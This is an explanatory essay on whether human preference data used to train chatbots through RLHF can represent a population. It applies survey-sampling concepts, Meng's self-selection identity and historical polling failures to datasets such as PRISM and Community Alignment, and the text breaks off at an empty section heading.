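# When Can Human Preference Data for AI Claim to Represent a Population?

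## Preference data, samples and the meaning of "representative"

Preference data record which of several AI responses a person chose, or how highly the person rated them. Companies use these data to train and compare chatbots. The people who supply them, called annotators, may be contractors, crowdworkers who take small paid tasks online, members of survey panels, or ordinary users of a product. Some developers describe their annotators as representative of a country or the general public. Most of the useful vocabulary for discussing such claims comes from survey researchers, who were debating when a group of people can stand for a larger one long before chatbots existed.

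### How preference data are made

The best-known training method that uses preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps, following the recipe OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Engineers first take a language model that only continues text and teach it to answer questions by training it on examples of good answers. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores how good a response is with a single number. In the last step, the language model generates many responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

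In an example from Lambert, a user's prompt tells a chatbot that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. One response bluntly tells them to practise their slides, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other is warmer, treats the stress as normal and suggests a quick practice run before resting. An annotator reads both and picks one. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale, from a strong preference for the first response, through a tie, to a strong preference for the second. Others use an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal, chosen or rejected, before they train the reward model, which discards much of this detail.

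The standard reward model takes its form from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that an annotator picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose 56% of annotators choose the warm response and 44% the blunt one. The best-fitting gap is then about 0.24 in favour of warmth, and the last step of RLHF pushes the chatbot towards the warm style for everyone who uses it. If the percentages were reversed, it would push the chatbot towards the blunt style. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, so the make-up of the annotator pool affects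 the scores only through the number of votes each response receives.

One variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected responses. Developers also collect choices inside their products, for instance by showing a user two answers to the same question, and the public website Arena does this to rank models. AI models now supply a growing share of the comparisons that people once made. Developers often hire a data vendor to collect the human comparisons. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks under instructions that both sides have agreed. Lambert lists how many people it takes to suitably represent a given population as one of the questions still open.

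### Populations, frames and samples

Say a developer wants to claim that most adults living in the United States would choose the warm response. Adults living in the United States are then the target population, the defined group that the claim is about. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), in its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), tells researchers to state the rules by which they define a population, including location, age and characteristics such as internet access. "Adults in the United States" and "adults in the United States who use chatbots" are different populations and may well have different tastes. It is not settled which population matters for AI. In *Position*, a paper urging AI researchers to learn from survey methods, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) acknowledge that they gloss over whether it should be the people who regularly use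 a model or those it affects.

Next the developer needs a sampling frame, the list or source from which to draw participants, such as a file of residential addresses. Anyone absent from that file, such as a person sleeping on the street, has no chance of selection. Bit by Bit's *3.3.1 Representation*, part of a textbook by the sociologist Matthew Salganik, calls the difference between the target population and the people in the frame coverage error. Coverage error does harm only if the missing people differ systematically from the rest, for example if they like warm responses more or less than people with an address do.

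In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection, though the chances need not be equal. In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up to take surveys or do tasks, and nobody knows how likely any given adult was to do so. Many annotation platforms recruit this way. A platform can draw names at random from its own members, but this produces a probability sample of the membership, not of adults in the United States, because everyone who never joined had no chance of selection and those who did join had an unknown one.

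### What "representative" can mean

The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers titled "Representative Sampling" in 1979 and 1980. They examined non-scientific writing, scientific writing outside statistics, the statistical literature of their day and the history of the idea from 1895 to 1939. They found that people used the word "representative" in quite different ways. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) lists six uses from the first two papers. Writers used the word as unsupported praise, or to describe a sample that no selective force had shaped, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal specimen, or a sample that covered the population's variety. They also used it as a loose term that they later made precise by describing the sampling method.

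Most readers probably picture a representative sample as a miniature of the population. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace this idea to the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. Kiaer promised an "approximate miniature" of the population and compared it to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one. Someone who has checked that the two barrels match can study the small one and draw conclusions about the large one. No sample can be a miniature in the strict sense, because a researcher cannot check every characteristic, and the combinations of characteristics would have to match as well. Two sexes, six age groups, four regions and five levels of education make 240 combinations. Adding five income bands and three party leanings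 brings the number to 3,600, more than a sample of 1,000 people could fill.

In a more modest sense, a sample is representative if it matches the population on a few chosen traits with known population totals, such as age, sex and region. Kiaer did this too, using census data to allocate interviews to counties and then choosing districts to reflect the country's main industries. How well such a sample represents the population on other traits depends on how closely they correlate with the matched ones. Chasalow and Levy repeat a teaching example in which a researcher estimates the average length of people's right arms by choosing people whose left arms are close to the average. This works because a person's two arms are nearly the same length. Age, sex and region may be much weaker guides to whether a person prefers a warm chatbot to a blunt one, and in that case even a perfect match on all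 three would not establish how common that preference is in the population. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) likewise holds that a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another.

Coverage requires only that every relevant group be present in the sample. The groups need not appear in their population proportions, and matching those proportions can even reduce coverage. As one measure of coverage, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard give the entropy −Σ sᵢ log sᵢ, where sᵢ is the share of the sample in group i. Entropy is highest when all groups are the same size. In a hypothetical country where 200 million adults live in cities and 50 million in the countryside, a sample split 80 to 20, like the population, has an entropy of 0.50 (using natural logarithms). A sample split 50 to 50 has an entropy of 0.69, so it has better coverage by this measure, although it is a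 worse miniature of the population.

Machine learning researchers tend to use "representative" in the coverage sense. Of 108 papers that introduced datasets in a special track of the NeurIPS conference in 2021, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found the coverage sense in 66 and the miniature sense in 15; a paper could use several senses. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in the course slides *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, explain the difference by purpose. A survey estimates a figure for a population, so its sample should include groups at their true frequency. A machine learning model has to learn a pattern that also holds for rare cases, so its builders oversample them. Both usages are reasonable, but a survey researcher who reads "representative annotators" in an AI paper may take it for a claim the AI researchers did not intend.

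The remaining sense is a basis for estimating population figures. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman moved the word from the sample to the method. A sample could look nothing like the population and still come from a representative method, provided that the researcher knew the chances of selection and used them in the estimate. Take the invented country again and draw 1,000 adults at random from the cities and 1,000 from the countryside. A city dweller's chance of selection is 1 in 200,000, so each one in the sample stands for 200,000 people. Each rural participant stands for 50,000. If 600 of the city group and 400 of the rural group choose the warm response, the estimate is

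(600 × 200,000 + 400 × 50,000) / 250,000,000 = 56%

The raw tally, 1,000 out of 2,000, would have given 50%, and a reward model trained on it would not have learned to score either response higher. When the chances of selection are known, the researcher can also calculate the likely sampling error, here about 2.5 percentage points either way at the usual 95% level. All this assumes that everyone selected takes part and answers. Even then, a sound method can produce a poor sample. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Frederick Stephan, who remarked in 1939 that long-run accuracy is little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw".

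The calculation is impossible with an opt-in panel, because nobody knows how many people each participant stands for. A developer can still produce an estimate from such a panel, but only by making assumptions about who joined. The same panel may still have good coverage, or match the population on age, sex and region. Kruskal and Mosteller therefore advised writers to use "representative" only with an account of how they obtained the sample. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard would have writers also state the population, the purpose and the intended sense of the word. That seems the least to ask of a claim about annotators, since almost any pool qualifies when the word is used in its weakest sense, as general praise.

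### Total survey error and annotation

Survey researchers consider problems with whom they survey and what they ask together, as total survey error, which Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, call the central organising structure of their field. Bit by Bit's *3.3 The total survey error framework* presents it as two inferences. A researcher who studies attitudes to online privacy in France must first infer each respondent's attitude from their answers (measurement), then infer the attitudes of all adults in France from those of the respondents (representation). A good sample cannot make up for bad questions, or vice versa.

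The framework also separates bias from variance. If a team ran the same survey 1,000 times, the bias would be the gap between the average result and the truth, and the variance would measure how widely the results scattered around their average. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance. A procedure with no bias and a standard deviation of 6 percentage points has an expected squared error of 0 + 36 = 36. One with a bias of 2 points and a standard deviation of 2 points has 4 + 4 = 8, and will usually land closer to the truth. A biased procedure can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased one if its bias is small enough, but the size of the bias is hard to know for a pool of volunteers.

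Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that annotation, like surveys, needs answers that capture the judgment of the person giving them, and people whose judgments represent those of the relevant population. Eckman and Kreuter's 2026 slides with Andrew Gordon of Prolific, a company that supplies online annotators, list the parallels item by item. The last column here applies them to the running example.

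| Source of error | In a survey | In annotation | Warm or blunt response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement: validity | The question may not measure the concept | The label may not reflect the concept | A click may show which response is more pleasant, not which helps more |
| Measurement: error | Interviewer effects | Annotator effects | An annotator habitually picks the longer response |
| Representation: coverage | The frame misses people | Annotators are missing | Some adults have no access to the platform |
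| Representation: sampling | Which people to select | Which annotators to employ | The platform offers the task to some members only |

Annotation differs from survey sampling in two ways. It has a further selection problem, because somebody has to choose the prompts and responses that annotators see. It also has a different aim. A survey estimates the share of a population that holds a view, whereas a developer wants a model that predicts judgments on material nobody has labelled yet. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter conclude that the labels on a single item need not mirror the population, as long as the labels across all items together reflect the population's views.

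More fundamentally, surveys and labelling differ in what counts as a mistake. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) write the classical survey model as Yᵢₜ = μᵢ + εᵢₜ, where the answer of person i on occasion t is that person's true value plus an error. The usual model for labelling is Yᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ, where the true value belongs to the item j and is the same for all annotators. This is reasonable when the question is whether a photograph contains a bicycle. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues allow the true label to differ between annotators. Under the usual labelling model, the 44% who would choose the blunt response have made an error, and a developer could properly outvote them. If each person has their own true preference, the 44% have answered correctly, and the split between 56 and 44 is the population figure that a sample of annotators would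 have to recover.

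## What AI developers have claimed about their annotators

The teams behind the early preference datasets did not claim to represent any population. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the judgments of hired labellers, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes this passage and describes a hiring and supervision process consistent with it. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.

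Anthropic took a looser approach with its Helpful and Harmless (HH) data, also from 2022. It let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and chose the workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) count 115 annotators behind some 169,000 comparisons, and note that 28 of them supplied most of the preferences. If Anthropic had drawn those 28 at random from a public that prefers the warm response to the blunt one by 56 to 44, a majority of them would have preferred the blunt one about one time in five.

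### PRISM's "census-representative" samples

To broaden the pool of annotators, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The participants, born in 75 countries, were paid £9 an hour to talk with 21 language models and rate the responses. The paper claims "census-representative samples" only for the UK and the US. Elsewhere the researchers aimed for coverage, running 33 national studies with quotas set so that each region of the world would have a similar number of participants.

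The census claim rests on age, ethnicity and gender. When Kirk and colleagues compared their samples with recent census data, they found that the US sample in particular leaned towards white, middle-aged people. They then selected subsets closer to the census, keeping 243 of the 386 UK participants and 230 of the 341 US participants. Some groups are still off by about 7 percentage points. The UK subset has too few people over 65 and the US subset has too many white participants. The researchers write that rebalancing makes the samples more representative but doesn't fully solve the problem. They also point out that a smaller sample matched to the census on these three traits is less representative on other traits. Even a true random sample of 230 people would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points.

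The PRISM researchers also acknowledge that participants had to speak English, were active internet users and chose this paid task themselves, and that samples of this size can only be so "representative" (their quotation marks). The abstract mentions none of this. A fuller claim would be that PRISM includes UK and US Prolific workers whose age, ethnicity and gender roughly match the census.

### Meta's survey and Meta's dataset

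Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, asked two groups of people to choose between AI responses, and they describe the groups differently. For one study, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 adults, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts from a pool of 60 and picked one of four responses to each. The researchers call these samples "nationally representative" and explain in a footnote that the samples match each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel, so the claim that the samples are representative depends on this matching.

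The other group produced Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. A data-labelling platform hired 3,603 annotators in the same five countries, at $28 to $90 an hour. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 annotators whose mix of age, gender and ethnicity is close to target figures, and they call this subset "balanced". They note that PRISM calls its samples "representative" after matching on the same three traits. They don't use that word for their own subset because they want to distinguish it from the YouGov survey, which also matched education and region.

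This matters because of education, which the researchers had also meant to match but could not. Among the US annotators, 77.1% had at least completed post-secondary education, and 8.2% had no more than secondary schooling. In the balanced US subset the figures are 76.5% and 9.4%, so balancing age, gender and ethnicity barely changed the education levels. Zhang and colleagues explain the skew by noting that crowdworkers tend to be well educated and that this project required everyone to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's auditors had to read the annotators' written explanations.

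The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but some groups were less likely than others to finish the work. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. The researchers ask readers not to treat even the balanced subset as a fully representative sample.

The two studies also have different target populations. The YouGov survey covers adults, while the dataset was supposed to mirror people who use generative AI in each country. In the balanced US subset, 18% of annotators are 55 or older, which is close to the target for AI users but about half the share among American adults. Either population is a reasonable choice, but the same sample can't represent both.

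Despite these cautions, the abstract describes Community Alignment as the "most representative" dataset of its kind to date. The comparison seems fair, since PRISM's rebalanced samples include only 473 people from two countries, but it doesn't show how closely Community Alignment's annotators match a population.

### Projects that ask the public

Some projects ask people what they want from AI instead of having them compare responses. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public to supply principles for a model's "constitution", a list that an AI model applies when it judges responses. Coyne describes this approach as one where an outside body chooses the principles instead of the designers, and gets its legitimacy from being representative or from some other source. In 2025 OpenAI ran a collective alignment survey about its own models' behaviour.

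Anthropic has since gathered opinions on a much larger scale, using an automated interviewer built on its model Claude. Anthropic (2025) first tried the tool on 1,250 professionals from crowdworker platforms, all of whom had a main job other than crowdwork. They included 125 scientists, 125 people in creative work, and 1,000 others whom the company calls the "general workforce", although 47% of this last group worked in education, in computing and mathematics, or in arts, design and media. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role as helping them with tasks rather than doing the tasks for them, but only 47% of the tasks in actual Claude conversations were of that kind. Anthropic offers several possible explanations, including that the interviewees differ from Claude's users and that people describe their own habits inaccurately.

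The main study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, followed within weeks. The company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account during one week in December 2025, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took the interview. The sampling frame is therefore clearly the list of account holders, but it is uncertain how those who accepted differ from those who ignored the invitation. Anthropic cautions that the interviewees are active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it, that Claude's users probably lean towards early adopters, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before fears. Some findings are worded more broadly than these limits allow. For example, the study reports that "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively", but the figure covers only Claude users who agreed to an interview.

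Anthropic (2026) went beyond its own users in its Public Record survey, which it describes as a "nationally representative" online survey of 51,993 Americans. YouGov recruited them from its panel in November and December 2025, with quotas in each state, and the results are weighted to census figures for state, age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. AI users' views can differ considerably from the public's. In the survey, 70% of people who don't use AI at all worried that it would displace jobs, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day.

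According to the survey's methods appendix, the surveyed population was internet users aged 16 and over, but the weights are meant to make the results representative of all US residents of that age. Residents who are not online are therefore represented only by internet users of the same age, education and so on, who may not share their views of AI. Anthropic reports a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, which covers chance variation between samples but not the possibility that people who join online panels feel differently about technology from those who don't. The note on limitations mentions neither problem. It says only that the survey captures beliefs in late 2025 and will serve as a baseline.

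| Project | People | Recruited through | Description | Matched or weighted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, UK and US subsets | 243 and 230 | Prolific | "Census-representative" | Age, ethnicity, gender |
| Community Alignment, survey | 15,000 | YouGov | "Nationally representative" | Age, gender, education, region, race (US only) |
| Community Alignment, subset of dataset | 2,215 | Labelling platform | "Balanced" | Age, gender, ethnicity |
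| Claude user interviews | 80,508 | Claude.ai accounts | Active Claude users | None reported |
| Public Record | 51,993 | YouGov | "Nationally representative" | State, age, gender, education, race or ethnicity |

None of the five mentions political views or frequency of AI use among the matched traits, though both could plausibly affect what people want from a chatbot.

### When a developer needs representative annotators

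A developer can have good reasons not to want a representative pool. Coyne argues that annotators can play three roles, each of which calls for a different way of choosing them.

In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. InstructGPT is the clearest example. In this role, it makes sense to hire people who agree with the designers and to overrule them when they stray, and complaints that the pool is unrepresentative are irrelevant. Coyne thinks extension suits questions of style, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks and it is clear who is responsible for the result. On this view, a developer may decide that its chatbot should be warm, and it needs a population sample only if it wants to claim that most adults would choose warmth.

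Annotators can also supply evidence, and who is qualified to supply it depends on the question. Annotators who judge whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine should know about medicines. Coyne cites Condorcet's jury theorem as a reason to use many annotators, but the theorem also shows why adding annotators cannot make up for a lack of knowledge. If 101 annotators judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority verdict will be right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. On a question that most people get wrong, a perfectly representative sample is therefore almost certain to give the wrong answer. If that question is about dosage, one competent pharmacist would be far more useful.

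This case for experts is strong wherever a correct answer exists, but "expert" should be defined broadly. People often best understand the harms they are exposed to, so a panel of similar specialists may overlook some. Coyne proposes a pool of people diverse enough to notice different kinds of harm, which makes it "representative" in the coverage sense.

Population proportions matter when the evidence concerns what a community believes or prefers, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. Developers often check annotators by how well they agree with one another, but Coyne points out that this test is inappropriate for such questions, because annotators drawn from a divided public should disagree. Removing people for disagreeing with the designers would be just as mistaken.

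Kirk and colleagues used a simulation to show how much it can matter who is asked. They repeatedly drew small groups from their US sample, let each group select the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited other participants. Groups of 100 tended to select better models than groups of 10 or 20. All-male groups selected models that suited the whole sample less well than those selected by mixed groups of the same size. All-white groups appeared to do better than mixed groups when results were averaged over the whole sample, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice when shown with others in the opening round. A representative pool can therefore improve the average result and still leave most people with a model that is not their favourite.

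The remaining role Coyne describes for annotators is authority. In this role they act like a small legislature, and their choices bind the developer because of whom they represent, whether or not the developer thinks they are right. Coyne requires that the group be a random or representative selection of the population and that the developer agree to be bound. The second condition is rarely met. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they could not give PRISM's participants any power over deployed models. Anthropic presents its survey as a way to understand the public's hopes and concerns and to meet them better, which is closer to collecting evidence than to handing over a decision. A public constitution comes closer to meeting the condition, provided that the company trains its model on the principles people chose.

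The first condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Coyne supports it by citing philosophers who would select political representatives by lottery. A lottery appeals partly because every citizen might be picked, which isn't true of an opt-in panel, however well its members match the census. Such a panel might still give good evidence of what the public wants, but it has a weaker claim to decide on the public's behalf.

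People will disagree about which questions belong to which role. Coyne would let the public decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, arguing that although the result is a fact, refusing to state it is a matter of democratic legitimacy. Others may well think that a chatbot should state the result whatever a panel prefers. Only 15% of respondents to Anthropic's Public Record survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, which is some reason not to leave contested matters to companies. But 43% trusted independent experts, so distrust of companies is not in itself an argument for annotators who mirror the population.

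A developer that advertises one role for its annotators but gives them another can mislead the public about who is responsible. If a company says its annotators represent the public, but trains them on its own examples and drops those who disagree, the company is still making the decisions while appearing to share the blame for them. Coyne compares this to what philosophers call agency laundering. OpenAI avoided the problem with InstructGPT by saying plainly whose preferences it was using.

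An annotator often fills several roles with one click. Someone who prefers a response about medication may be reacting to its accuracy, its tone or its politics, and no single pool of annotators is right for judging all three. Coyne would therefore split the work. Pharmacists might check the dose, for example, while a population sample judges whether the wording offends. Someone still has to decide how much each judgment counts when they conflict, and Coyne leaves open whether that should be the designers, the experts or the public.

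## Why volunteers differ from the population, and why size does not help

Annotators choose whether to sign up, which makes it hard for a developer to recruit a group that mirrors the public. People who sign up for paid online tasks may differ from everyone else in the opinions the developer wants to measure. Hiring more of them narrows the margin of error but does not remove any such bias.

### From the public to the pool

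To enter a preference dataset, an adult has to be online, hear of the panel, join it, stay active and accept the task. Some people drop out at each step. This biases the data whenever those who drop out would have answered differently from those who carry on.

Opt-in panels entirely miss people without internet access. The polling company Gallup advises against using them to study subjects closely related to internet access, such as older people on low incomes. Opinions about chatbots may well be another such subject, since someone who is never online has probably never used one.

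People who are online still have to come across the panel. According to NORC's *Using Nonprobability Survey Samples Can Be Dangerous Gamble*, that depends on whether they happen to see an advert, use a rewards programme or click a link, and nobody can tell who never saw the invitation. Heavy internet users have more chances to see it. Joining means giving personal details to a website in return for small payments. Someone who distrusts technology companies is probably less willing to do that, and may also like AI less.

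Members tend to leave if they find the work dull or if, like Meta's older annotators, they find the software hard to use. Those who remain can usually see what a task involves before they accept it, so a member who dislikes chatbots can pick a different task. PRISM's task was a sizable commitment, taking 70 minutes on average.

PRISM's participants were familiar with AI for their time. Kirk and colleagues report that in late 2023, 84% of them had used a language model, either directly or inside another product, and only 10% were not familiar with them at all. A later survey by the research firm SSRS (2025) and Elon University found that 52% of US adults use AI assistants. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because PRISM covered many countries and counted indirect use, but the gap is large even though PRISM's figure is older. Familiarity matters because it is associated with opinion.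 In Anthropic's Public Record survey, for example, AI users and non-users differed in how much they worried about jobs.

### Meng's identity

The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out exactly how much damage this kind of self-selection does to an average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that

sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

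Here f is the share of the population that takes part, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. For a question with two possible answers, σ is largest when opinion is evenly split, at 0.5. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and giving a particular answer. It is positive if people who prefer the warm response are more likely to take part than people who prefer the blunt one, and zero if both groups are equally likely to take part.

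To prove the formula, let R be 1 for each person who takes part and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be each person's answer. The sample mean is the population average of R × Y, divided by f, so it differs from the population mean by the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. The covariance is the correlation between R and Y times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. The formula holds for any sample, random or not, if the recorded answers are true.

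Suppose that 260 million adults are evenly split between the warm and the blunt response, and a developer hires 3,000 annotators. The share f is about 0.0012%, which makes √((1 − f)/f) about 294. If ρ is 0.0002, the error is

0.0002 × 294 × 0.5 = 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points. The developer would find that 52.9% of annotators prefer warmth.

When so few people take part, a correlation of only 0.0002 can reflect a substantial difference in participation rates. In this example, about 12.2 of every million people who prefer the warm response become annotators, compared with 10.9 of every million who prefer the blunt one, so people who prefer warmth are about an eighth more likely to take part. Being just 2.4% more likely to get through each of the five steps from being online to accepting the task would produce that difference. Biases at different steps can also cancel out, though a developer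 has no particular reason to expect this.

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be equally accurate on average:

effective sample size ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

For the 3,000 annotators, this comes to about 290. A developer would do about as well with a random sample of 290 adults, if all of them answered.

Now suppose the developer hires 300,000 annotators in the same way. If people who like warmth are still an eighth more likely to take part, 52.9% of annotators will again choose it. The conventional margin of error shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.2, but the effective sample size is still about 290. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The error stays the same because √((1 − f)/f) falls to a tenth of its earlier value while the correlation rises tenfold, since taking part is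 now less rare.

The same bias would carry over into a reward model. If the public prefers warmth by 56 to 44, but people who like it are an eighth more likely to participate, the recorded split becomes about 59 to 41. The gap between the two scores that best fits the data then grows from 0.24 to 0.36. More comparisons from the same pool would only make the estimate of this wrong gap more precise.

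Random selection avoids the problem because it keeps ρ tiny. In a simple random sample, chance alone produces a correlation of roughly 1 divided by the square root of the population size, or 0.00006 for 260 million adults. When people choose whether to respond, nothing keeps the correlation that small. From a large survey of the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, are about as accurate as a random sample of 400. If the correlation were 0.05, answers from half of all eligible voters would be no more accurate than that sample of 400.

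Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample, because everyone in it took part. Researchers can work it out only after learning the true population figure from another source, as pollsters do on election night, and no such source exists for most questions about chatbots.

### Large surveys that missed

The best-known failure of a large sample is from 1936. The *Literary Digest*, an American magazine that had correctly predicted the previous five presidential elections, mailed about 10 million postcards asking people how they would vote, and nearly 2.4 million came back. The magazine's final report, reproduced on the website History Matters, gave 1,293,669 votes (57% of the two-man total) to the Republican Alfred Landon and 972,897 to President Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won with 62.5% of the votes cast for the two men, 19.6 points more than in the poll. By Meng's formula, the postcards were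 about as informative as a random sample of six voters.

Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, argues that differences between people who replied and people who didn't caused more of the poll's error than the mailing list, which textbooks usually blame. The magazine had compiled the list largely from telephone directories and car registrations in the middle of the Depression. Lusinchi uses a Gallup poll of May 1937 that asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* postcard and whether they had sent it back. Lusinchi estimates that 56.6% of everyone on the list favoured Roosevelt, so the magazine would have picked the right winner if they had all replied. On this estimate, the list accounts for 5.9 points of the error, and the difference between those who replied and those who didn't accounts for the other 13.7. Nearly a third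 of Landon's supporters returned the card, compared with a fifth of Roosevelt's. Lusinchi suggests that opponents of Roosevelt's New Deal took the chance to express their anger.

The exact split is uncertain because 64% of the people in the Gallup poll who had received a postcard said they had returned it, when the true figure was 24%, and Lusinchi had to correct for this with some rough assumptions. But the general point is plausible, and worrying for AI developers, because people with strong feelings about AI may be unusually keen to take part in an AI study, or to avoid one. The *Digest*'s good record is not reassuring either, because a pool that gave accurate answers to earlier questions can fail on a new one if willingness to take part becomes linked to the answer.

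Much more careful surveys were wrong in a similar way in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compares three online surveys of COVID-19 vaccination among American adults with the counts of doses given published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Responses | Whom it invited | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
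|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Random sample of active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 per wave | Random sample of households with a known phone number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | About 1,000 per wave | Members of a panel recruited by post from random addresses | 4.2 points |

In April 2021 the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10. Its margin of error was too small to see on a graph, so anyone who relied on that margin would have been almost certain that a wrong answer was right. The 95% interval of the small Axios-Ipsos survey contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

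Both large surveys invited people at random from a long list instead of using an opt-in panel. Their estimates were still wrong, probably because of who was missing from the list and who ignored the invitation. In the Facebook survey, people with no more than a high school education made up 21% of the weighted sample but 39% of adults. Education cannot fully explain the error, because the Census survey matched the population on education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Ipsos put more effort into recruitment, giving tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. Only 21 such people took part in one March wave, but leaving them out would have raised the vaccination estimate by half a point.

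Small samples can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues compared three other small or medium-sized online surveys with the CDC's figures, and two did not match.

### When the aim is a ranking

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who designed the Facebook survey, agree in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination. But they argue that its critics judged it by the wrong standard, because they built it to detect changes and compare places, which a biased survey can do if its bias is similar everywhere. By early May 2021, its ranking of the states by vaccination rate correlated at 0.8 with the CDC's. They calculate that by summer a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states equally well. They also note that Meng's correlation is hard to interpret when some people misreport their own vaccination, because it then reflects both bad sampling and wrong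 answers.

This defence is convincing for rankings of states but less so for changes over time. The survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The defence also does not justify using such a survey to estimate how many people hold a view.

Developers often care less about percentages than about which of two responses, or which of 20 models, people prefer. An opt-in panel can get this right if its bias is smaller than the gap between the models, or if the bias affects all of them equally. Annotators who rate every model generously don't change the order, but annotators who are unusually fond of warmth can, because they favour the warmer models.

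PRISM gives some idea of how much a ranking depends on who is in the sample. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 participants, then repeated the ranking for subgroups. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation must be chance, because when the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 100 participants, the top places were spread fairly evenly among ten models.

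OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Arena (then called Chatbot Arena). This may be partly because different people took part, but PRISM's participants also discussed more controversial subjects and fewer coding problems, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the people from the effect of the topics.

In their third case study, Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups of PRISM participants choosing a model for everybody. Larger mixed groups were less likely to choose a model that fell below a minimum level of satisfaction, wherever that minimum was set. But restricted groups, such as all-male groups, all-white groups and groups of people aged 45 or over, tended to leave people outside them worse off even though each group had 100 members.

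So a larger random sample does help, up to a point, because it reduces the effect of chance. Increasing the size did not remove the bias from asking only men. The simulation probably understates the problem a developer would face, since everyone in it was a Prolific worker who had agreed to talk to chatbots for over an hour. Because some volunteers were choosing for other volunteers, it cannot show how either group differs from people who would never have signed up. The US sample was also only a few hundred people, so a group of 100 drawn from it was choosing partly for itself.

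### Opt-in panels against probability panels

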